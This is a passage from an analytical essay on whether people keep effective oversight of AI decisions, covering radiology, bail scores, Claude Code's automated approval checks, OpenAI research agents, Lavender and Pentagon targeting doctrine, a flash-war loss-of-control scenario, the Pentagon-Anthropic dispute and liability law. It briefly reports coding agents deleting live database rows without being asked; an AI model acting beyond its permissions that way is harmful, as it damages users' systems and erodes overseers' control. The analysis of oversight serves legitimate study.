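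People can overrule an AI without checking it. The software showed a preview of each suspected clot, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recorded whether radiologists moved the cursor over it. Those who did this for about a quarter of alerts accepted 91 per cent of the AI's positive findings. Those who did it rarely and those who did it most often each accepted 81 per cent. The radiologists who rarely used the previews may have ignored the AI, while those who used them most seem to have examined its findings before disagreeing.

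Judges show less sign of becoming more deferential. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on scores that predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. In the first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70 per cent of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who hadn't seen it. In Virginia, the recommendations influenced sentences less over time.

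This is good evidence that judges don't automatically defer to a score, but the score in the trial was a simple sum of nine factors. One analysis also found that the score was wrong about defendants more often than the judges were, so overruling it wasn't necessarily a mistake. Unlike firms, courts also don't lose business to faster competitors.

A study of 62 judges by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that some did better than the algorithm when they overruled it. These judges tended to jail defendants whose files mentioned aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of how a defendant will behave. The first group had information that raised *c* in the formula, while the second group's attention to addresses mostly raised *f*.

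In the best-known field study of hiring, published in 2018, Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li examined 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with employees who left sooner. Firms would probably have done better to give these managers less discretion, at least if they cared mainly about how long employees stayed.

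More recent studies of education help explain why experts don't reliably intervene when needed. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), on college advising, cites research in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own knowledge was more valuable, and too little when it was less valuable. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), on college admissions, cites an experiment in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. Such reviewers may overrule a system quite often and still miss the errors that matter.

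People can also improve a system by giving it information instead of correcting it afterwards. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), an AI model became more accurate when radiologists supported it, and its confidence became a better guide to whether it was right. A hospital might therefore keep its experts at work after letting the model make the final decision.

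### Programmers who stop approving each step

Software developers have gone furthest in letting AI work alone, and their tools record what they do. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, writes code, runs commands and changes files. It originally asked the user's permission before each action by default, but users could choose to approve all actions automatically.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

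Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise differently and have not necessarily given up control. Beginners approve each step in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when there is a problem. This is plausible, because someone who watches an agent and stops it when it makes a mistake may well have more effective control than someone who approves 60 actions an hour.

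The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of oversight than it looks. Beginners can refuse an action when Claude asks, but people who approve everything automatically can object only by interrupting, so interruptions could rise even if people objected to fewer actions overall. Users also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with oversight. According to Anthropic, 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17 per cent came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent because the user already had enough help. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

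Anthropic mentions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input, and that some people may only be changing a default setting they never liked. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so those with 750 sessions must have started several a day. This unusual group may have trusted the agent more from the beginning.

The longest periods of unsupervised work also grew. Most turns lasted under a minute, but the longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. Because the increase was steady across model releases, Anthropic infers that people had been delegating less than existing models could handle. Anthropic sells these models, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

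Humans were also less involved in harder work. When customers' own software requested actions from Claude, 87 per cent of the actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on complex tasks. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people may stop doing it first on the tasks that are hardest to oversee in other ways.

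Programming is a favourable case for Anthropic's interpretation because a developer can run the code, test it and compare it with the old version before anyone uses it. Anthropic acknowledges that checking may take much more effort in law, medicine or finance. An insurance manager who let an agent settle claims all afternoon could interrupt it at any time, but she would see little on her screen to help her judge when she should.

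### Handing over the check

In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for many Claude Code users. A separate program examines each action and blocks any that seem dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change with evidence that people weren't really checking requests. Users had been approving 97 per cent of them, but most requests are harmless, so Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it was measuring. They refused the command 13.6 per cent of the time, while the automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate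 fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

Human review would have added almost nothing to the automated check. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, or 5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent of those it blocked. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. Six is a small number, but the result fits the suspicion that the errors a good system misses are also the hardest for people to see.

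The testers had less reason to be careful than developers who could lose their own files. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3 per cent contained harm on the level of deleting rows from a live database that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. But users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

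Simon Willison, who blogs about programming, accepts that constant approval requests don't make people safe, but points out that the automated check still missed 11 per cent of dangerous commands. Those misses matter more if people respond to the check by letting agents do more. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

People seem to pay attention when they are asked to approve something worth reviewing. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of its requests to carry out single actions. A plan may be easier to judge than a cryptic command, and rejecting it early saves more work. Many rejections were probably about taste rather than safety. Still, a firm that wanted real oversight would do better to ask its staff to review a few plans than hundreds of commands.

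Developers who use the automated check have given up a veto they mostly weren't using, and are probably safer as a result. They still have formal control, because they can change the setting, and they can still look at the finished code. But they now rely on a second AI system to check the first, and they will rarely see the cases in which both are wrong. Among business customers, users of the check also submitted about 25 per cent more code changes. The check may not have caused the increase, but an advantage like that would put pressure on a firm like Northern in the two-insurer game.

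### Research agents at OpenAI

Researchers at OpenAI are delegating longer tasks to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of assignments to monitor a training run but only 25 per cent of those to write code for the systems that run finished models.

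A researcher can leave an agent to complete a task without help and still check its work line by line afterward. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). If they have learned to give agents the tasks agents are good at, the success rate would rise even without a better model, and choosing tasks this way would itself be a form of control.

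Review is clearly worthwhile when an agent fails more than half the time, because a reviewer who can recognise failures at all will fix far more mistakes than she introduces. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes. The behaviour of OpenAI's researchers therefore doesn't yet show whether people keep checking a system that outperforms them.

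Firms may already find it hard to check everything their AI agents do. Infobae reports that each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent activity per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. If a working day is eight hours, a researcher who only supervised would have about 10 minutes for each hour of agents' work. That may be plenty of time to watch a training run, but it is probably too little to find a subtle fault in code that took agents several hours to write.

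People were still choosing most of the direction. Researchers who worked on the first stage of training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all the central ideas they identified. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of their colleagues said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was his own but worked well only after the agent suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

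### Why radiologists kept their jobs

Radiology is the usual counterexample to predictions that AI will take over a profession. Hinton advised against training more radiologists at a conference in Toronto in 2016, saying it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, or ten at most. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that neither of the two other AI pioneers on stage objected.

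Ten years later, the United States had about 10 per cent more active radiologists, according to an economist interviewed for *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, and hospitals were struggling to fill vacancies. Hinton has since said that he was speaking only about image analysis and that radiologists will work with AI.

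His forecast about jobs was wrong, but several of the reasons have nothing to do with people checking machines. Radiologists' caseloads grew by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI made scans cheaper and faster. Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, a summary of an essay by the researcher Deena Mousa, reports that radiologists spend only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images, that only 48 per cent use AI at all, and that models can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when used at a different hospital. Radiologists who don't use AI aren't checking it, so their jobs are evidence of slow adoption.

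Hospitals that use AI have a financial reason to keep a doctor in charge of reading scans. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said he could replace many radiologists with AI now. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, an article that disagrees with him, says health-system leaders see regulation as the obstacle. If Katz means it, some hospitals would stop having doctors check the AI's readings as soon as the payment rules allowed it.

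David Lubarsky, another hospital chief on the same panel, made a narrower claim. Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI* quotes him saying that AI is right 99.97 per cent of the time about low-risk patients with an "essentially negative scan". The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that called every scan normal would be right about all the normal ones. The hospital needs to know how often the AI misses disease, because it can't tell in advance which scans are normal.

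Suppose a hospital could identify a group of patients for whom the AI missed a tumour only 3 times in 10,000 and made no other mistakes. A radiologist who caught all three would still increase the total number of errors if she reported tumours in more than three healthy patients. But if missing a tumour is 100 times as bad as ordering an unnecessary second scan, she could order almost 300 unnecessary scans and still do more good than harm. The hospital would dismiss her if it only counted errors, but might keep her, depending on her salary, if it considered their consequences. She would also have to stay alert through more than 3,000 scans for each tumour she found, and Anthropic's testers had stopped noticing much after 50 requests.

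### Slow adoption and continued checking

Most businesses in the United States don't yet have to decide whether to keep checking AI systems that outperform their staff. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) reports that 25 per cent of American businesses used AI, according to the bank's December figures from a Census Bureau survey. The survey asks whether a business has used AI in any of its functions in the past two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, so part of the increase since then comes from the new wording.

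Larger firms are more likely to use AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which covers the period up to early May, reported that 37 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with about 20 per cent nationally. The rate was 34 per cent in finance and insurance and around 14 per cent in retail. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses the same survey, found that 57 per cent of firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions.

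These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that technologies spread slowly, but they don't support the further claim that people stay in control once a firm has adopted AI. The survey's 25 per cent includes any firm that uses AI, however much or little it checks the output. A shop whose owner drafted one advertisement with a chatbot last week and rewrote every line counts the same as an insurer that lets a model settle all its claims unchecked.

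Checking may partly explain slow adoption. An insurer that has to review every decision saves little by buying a system, so it has less reason to hurry than a rival that expects to lay off its reviewers. If this pattern is common, the firms that adopt fastest will tend to be those that check least, and the average firm's caution will be a poor guide to how most AI decisions get made.

Like the Mayo Clinic's radiologist numbers, broader employment figures don't show whether anyone still checks the AI. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) describes an OECD survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries. Over the previous year, 39 per cent of firms that used AI had added staff and 11 per cent had cut staff, compared with 12 per cent of non-users that had made cuts. Using AI therefore didn't make firms noticeably more likely to shrink.

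*The Tribune's AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc (2026)* reports a slightly more relevant survey, of 2,473 small-business owners who had graduated from a Goldman Sachs programme. It found that 86 per cent used AI, far more than in the Census figures, probably because people who join such a programme are unusually keen to try new things. Only 18 per cent of the users had fully integrated it into their core operations. The share using it for financial analysis and planning had risen from 18 to 42 per cent in two years, yet about 74 per cent had no formal policy on how employees should use it. The owner of a firm with five employees may check everything himself and need no policy, but in a larger firm the lack of one probably means that each employee decides how much to check.

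## Whether the speed of war forces militaries to delegate

An army that checks its AI systems too slowly may lose a war, not just customers as a firm would. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the pressure to act quickly grows as armies use more AI. Sensors produce more information than staff can read, so commanders use AI to make sense of it and decide faster. Their enemies do the same, and combat speeds up. Eventually nobody can assess the situation in time, and people have to let AI decide. Commanders on each side might prefer that everyone automated less, but they don't trust the enemy to hold back.

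In a fictional example from Hendrycks and colleagues, officials first ask AI for advice and find that it reliably makes better decisions than they do. A new weapon then shortens the warning time before an attack, so leaders reluctantly let AI retaliate by itself. One system mistakenly detects an attack and strikes back, the other side's systems respond, and the war is over before anyone works out how it began. They call this a flash war, after the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010. A flash war would be harder to stop than a market crash because nobody can pause both sides the way an exchange can halt trading for everyone.

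Hendrycks and colleagues use the example of Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty on 26 September 1983 when a Soviet early-warning system reported several American nuclear missiles. Petrov correctly judged it a false alarm. Hendrycks and colleagues think an AI in his place could have started a nuclear war. That would depend on the AI's instructions, and Petrov's superiors might also have doubted the warning. But Petrov did use knowledge that the warning system lacked. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles.

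People don't always judge so well. In October 1962, American ships dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine armed with a nuclear torpedo. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the captain and the political officer both consented to launch it. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's commander, happened to be aboard and talked the captain out of it. This incident supports requiring several people to agree more than it supports trusting whoever is in charge.

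### A 10 per cent risk of extinction

Hendrycks and colleagues think rational leaders may risk extinction to avoid losing a war. In their hypothetical example, making weapons more autonomous carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superhuman AI, which could mean extinction, while refraining carries a 99 per cent chance of losing a war.

Suppose victory or peace is worth 1, extinction 0 and defeat *d*, and that autonomous weapons guarantee victory unless they cause extinction. If automating carries a 10% chance of extinction, it is worth 0.9. If refraining carries a 99% chance of defeat and otherwise leads to victory or peace, it is worth 0.01 + 0.99*d*. Refraining is better only if *d* is above about 0.9, that is, if defeat is less than about a tenth as bad as extinction.

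Many leaders would say that defeat is worse than risking extinction by automating. But extinction would also kill everyone in the enemy's country and in neutral ones, and prevent any later generations, whereas Germany and Japan recovered from total defeat in 1945. A leader who gave all these people equal weight could easily decide not to automate, but one who cared mainly about staying in power would do it.

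The example also assumes that war is certain. If the chance of war is only 5 per cent, a country that refrains from automating has just under a 5 per cent chance of defeat. If people could lose control of the weapons in peacetime too, automating still carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction. Even if defeat is as bad as extinction, refraining is therefore better unless the chance of war is above about 10 per cent. However, refraining might itself make a country more likely to be attacked.

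If both sides automate and each runs an independent 10 per cent risk, the combined risk is 19 per cent, and neither side can count on the victory that made the risk seem worth taking. The example shows that leaders could face the same dilemma as the two insurers, with far more to lose, but it gives no reason to think that real leaders face odds like these or that they must automate everything or nothing.

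### Decisions that can wait and decisions that can't

Missile defence is the clearest case where people may be too slow. A missile that travels 1,000 metres a second and appears on radar 30 kilometres away arrives in 30 seconds. A crew might have time to approve one interception, but not 40. They can still decide beforehand where and when the system may fire, and at what kinds of objects.

Some decisions in cyber defence are more urgent than others. Hendrycks and colleagues describe MonsterMind, a system that, according to a 2014 leak, the US National Security Agency was developing to detect and block cyberattacks automatically. It was also suggested that the system might one day strike back automatically. An attack has to be blocked at once, but retaliation can usually wait until someone has identified the attacker, which is often difficult.

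With drones, the problem is often communication rather than speed. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that can continue alone may still reach its target. If the pilot has already chosen a particular tank, the drone only has to follow it for the last few hundred metres. A drone that searches an area and picks its own target makes a much more important decision, although both drones could be called autonomous.

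Governments usually have days or weeks to decide whether to go to war. The exception is a surprise attack that might destroy their weapons before they can use them, but even then, how much time they have depends partly on earlier choices. A country whose nuclear submarines would survive a first strike can wait to see whether the missiles are real.

Lists of people to kill don't usually have to be ready in seconds either, but armies may still want a great many names quickly.

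### Lavender in Gaza

The best-documented example is Lavender, an AI system that Israel used in Gaza after October 2023. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* in April 2024. According to Common Dreams, his sources were six Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand involvement in AI targeting. They were anonymous, so outsiders can't easily check what they said.

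Lavender marked suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones. The officers told Abraham that the army "almost completely relied" on it in the first weeks of the war, when it marked as many as 37,000 people. According to the passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), officers could adopt its lists without thoroughly checking why it had marked someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One source said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to check that the target was a man. They did so knowing that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

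If that rate applied to the whole list, Lavender had marked about 3,700 people by mistake. The 20-second check could catch a mistake only if the person was a woman. A man wrongly marked as a militant would pass, so the check probably caught very few errors.

The Israeli army replied that the data was only advisory and that people made the key decisions, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported. It also denied using AI to identify terrorists and said it reviewed targets carefully before strikes, according to Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, a summary of a CNN report. It did not deny that Lavender existed, as Nover pointed out in *Israel's lethal AI*. The army's claim that the system was advisory and the officers' claim that they barely checked it can both be true, because someone who approves a name after 20 seconds has formally made the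 decision.

The speed of combat doesn't explain why the checks were so short. The Conversation describes another system in the +972 report, called Where's Daddy?, which alerted the army when a marked person had gone home, often to his family. The army was waiting for many of these people and could have used the time to check who they were. Spending half an hour on each of 37,000 names would have taken 100 reviewers about a month of full-time work (185 hours each), which is a lot of skilled work in wartime but feasible.

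The Israeli army seems to have wanted more targets than its staff could properly examine. Abraham's article in AllSides' *‘Lavender’* (2024) reports that the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, wrote in a 2021 book about a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets.

If the officers' account is right, they had formal control over each strike but hardly any effective control, because they lacked both time and information. Their commanders had more control. Abraham reported that the army approved the wide use of Lavender after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent of them correct. This check was an audit, one of the methods that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The commanders learned from it how often Lavender was wrong and decided that the error rate was acceptable. They could have ordered longer checks of each strike, so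 the officers' weak control was largely the commanders' choice.

### Current practice in the United States and Ukraine

The American military's best-known AI targeting system is the Maven Smart System, which combines data from sources such as satellites and drones to help staff find and choose targets. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, reported in 2024 that an Army corps using it in exercises had matched the output of a targeting team from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of about 2,000. The corps hoped to make 1,000 decisions about targets in an hour. At that rate, 20 people would have 72 seconds of staff time for each decision, compared with two hours for 2,000 people, so much of the time pressure would come from having fewer staff.

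American planners do cite speed as a reason to delegate. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revised targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. A new chapter predicts a move from systems in which a person initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It gives the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI as reasons the military may need "completely autonomous systems". Hendrycks and colleagues predicted something close to this, including that each side would expect the other to automate.

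But the chapter is about the future, and the doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. It said a person is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" but didn't say which decisions are critical. Some targeting experts hope AI could also make targeting more careful, for example by comparing a proposed target with public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review.

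On 30 September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* quotes him saying that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". He seems to have meant that the Pentagon develops and buys weapons too slowly, which is a different problem from officers having too little time to decide whether to fire. The command is still a plan, with a target date of October 2027, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. But the Army has ordered its staff to speed up work on "autonomous fires". On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported that the project's leaders had set deadlines for the next steps, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

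The war in Ukraine should be a good test, since both sides are under intense pressure and change their technology quickly. Drones cause an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties, according to The Straits Times, but pilots can fly them remotely, so this figure doesn't show how often AI chooses the targets. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in conflict zones only in "some select instances", according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report from November 2026. These activists want a ban, so they have little reason to understate the problem. So far, even intense competition seems to have produced far more remote control than full delegation, though this may be because drones aren't yet good enough at choosing targets for armies to want to delegate more.

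### What the rules require

Commanders have reason to distrust a weapon they can't predict, since it might hit their own troops or start a fight they didn't want. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary quoted by Hendrycks and colleagues, expects complex and opaque technologies to cause accidents, and notes that deterrence reduces "attacks, not accidents".

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A summary by the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, adds that a weapon must have proved reliable under realistic conditions.

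The directive is weaker than it may sound. It doesn't require a person to approve each strike, and "appropriate" has never had a clear definition, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 version imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The directive also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, which may include software like Lavender that only produces a list of names. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon in its own right.

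There are also doubts about whether officials follow the Pentagon's softer guidelines. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the guidelines. Some projects were at an early stage, and 10 is a small sample. But the uncertainty about monitoring is worrying, because monitoring is supposed to replace the approval of every decision. The office that helps staff follow the guidelines had filled only three of its 10 posts.

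The rules are also changing. In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That same month, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would write the requirement for human judgement into statute. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system and stop it, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The draft would also direct the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It would have them tested by an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

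Governments have been most willing to promise human control over nuclear weapons. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use them. Their statement was not a treaty and included no way to verify compliance. The Senate committee's draft would go further and prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But it wouldn't prohibit AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, and it wouldn't bind China or Russia.

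Trump's June memorandum also revoked Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and the guidance issued under it, which had barred agencies from removing people from steps critical to a president's decision on whether to use nuclear weapons. The replacement policies may well contain the same ban, but Trump's memorandum doesn't mention nuclear weapons, and part of the new guidance is classified.

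Even a firm promise that a person will decide wouldn't be enough if that person had four minutes and only an AI's assessment to go on. Petrov was useful because he had reasons to doubt his system and was willing to act on them.

### Talks at the United Nations

A rule that bound every country would remove much of the competitive pressure, as the fine on both insurers did in the earlier game. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a rule.

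In September 2026 the United States and Russia got several safeguards removed from a draft text, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relays a Washington Post report. One would have required a person to verify AI-chosen targets before a strike. Others would have required systems to work "predictably" and "reliably". American policy already requires reliability, so the United States probably objected to an international obligation rather than to reliable weapons.

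Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November without a decision to negotiate a treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Members agreed instead to spend two years developing an "instrument", and Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that experts may recommend making it binding.

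Ukraine was among the countries that supported a binding protocol or were open to one, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. Ukraine may need autonomous drones more than almost any other country, so its position fits the idea that governments can want everyone to hold back while feeling unable to do so alone. The position of the United States and Russia fits that idea less well, because they turned down a chance to restrain their rivals as well as themselves. They may expect to win the race, or doubt that anyone could enforce the rules. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would struggle to tell whether a drone's software waits for a person's approval.

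### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy. That September it demanded that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the summary of its court petition in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Negotiations failed, and in March 2026 Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which stopped defence contractors from using its models in their work for the Pentagon. Amodei said he objected because AI wasn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

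Anthropic challenged two designations, made under different laws, in separate courts. In August a judge in California ruled in its favour, finding that the government had violated its right to free speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", and that the Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage". The restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing some tasks for government users. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety limits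 into its product.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed several earlier rulings that favoured the government (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

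Anthropic wanted a guarantee that a person would make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon says that people already make such decisions, but it wanted to be free to change this without a supplier's permission. Neither side was asking to put AI in charge. Trump's June memorandum applies the same demand to the whole industry by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially modify it without the government's approval.

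The dispute is some evidence against the claim that militaries will accept any opaque system that performs well. The Pentagon had used Claude in operations against Iran, yet excluded it partly because officials couldn't be sure what it would do. However, they worried that it would refuse an order, not that it would kill the wrong people. Under the memorandum, agencies must also quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers, which are also opaque.

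The Pentagon has a reasonable case, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board, and a commander needs to know that a missile-defence system will fire. But denying suppliers a say doesn't give officers more time or information to judge an AI's recommendations, and it removes one outside check on how far the military delegates. Unless Congress passes something like the Senate committee's draft, the main American rule on human judgement in autonomous weapons will remain a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite on its own.

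## Whether legal liability slows delegation or speeds it up

A hospital or an insurer, unlike the Pentagon, can't rewrite the rules that bind it, including the law that makes it pay for harm. Some people therefore expect liability to slow delegation even where managers want to delegate quickly.

The argument that liability slows delegation is strongest for opaque systems. A firm that can't foresee when its system will fail can't estimate what the failures will cost, and if someone sues, it can't show a court how the system reached its decision. One fault can also affect thousands of customers, whereas an insurer's claims handlers make different mistakes, most of them small. If a model misreads the same clause in 4,000 policies and each mistake costs £5,000, the insurer owes £20 million. A prudent board might therefore keep its staff even if the model made fewer mistakes on average.

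Whether liability slows or speeds delegation depends largely on which legal rule applies. Under negligence, people pay for the harm they cause only if they failed to take reasonable care. The level of care a court expects is called the standard of care, and a doctor must meet that of a reasonably competent doctor in the same field. Under strict liability for products, the injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

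Suppose a hospital's doctors cause £5 million of harm a year through wrong diagnoses, and a new system would cause £3 million. If the hospital had to pay for all the harm either way, it would save £2 million a year by delegating. Under negligence law, it might pay only £1 million for its doctors' errors, because competent doctors would have made most of them too. If it had to pay the full £3 million for the system's errors, it would lose £2 million a year by delegating. Liability can therefore slow delegation to a better system, but only if the law is stricter about the system's errors than about the doctors'.

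### How a better machine becomes a legal duty

In *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) expect that American law will eventually treat people more harshly. They argue that once a system is clearly better than doctors at some kind of diagnosis, a hospital will be negligent if it doesn't use it.

American courts once seldom found doctors negligent if they had done what other doctors usually did. But by 2009 almost half the states had started to judge doctors by what a reasonable doctor would do. Courts had applied this standard to other trades much earlier. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand found a tugboat's owner negligent because the boat had no working radio to receive storm warnings, although carrying one was not yet a general custom. He wrote that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. In a later opinion he set out a test under which it is negligent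 to omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent.

Medicine has changed quickly under such rules. In 1910 a court in Washington State did not treat a doctor's failure to take an X-ray as clear negligence, but by 1928 a court in Oregon accepted that it could be enough to support a claim. Automated defibrillators became the standard for first responders about a decade after the first articles on their clinical use. Froomkin and colleagues expect AI to spread even faster, because a hospital can send its scans to a remote computer instead of buying a machine.

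Hand's test can require a hospital to use AI and then no longer require it to employ a doctor to check the results. Suppose software costs $20 a scan and cuts the chance of missing a blood clot from 2 to 1 per cent. If a missed clot does $300,000 of harm on average, the software prevents $3,000 of expected harm per scan, so a hospital that doesn't use it is negligent. Now suppose a radiologist who reviews the software's findings costs $50 a scan and catches one more clot in every 10,000 scans. She prevents only $30 of expected harm per scan, so the hospital could dismiss her without being negligent, even if she never introduced an error of her own.

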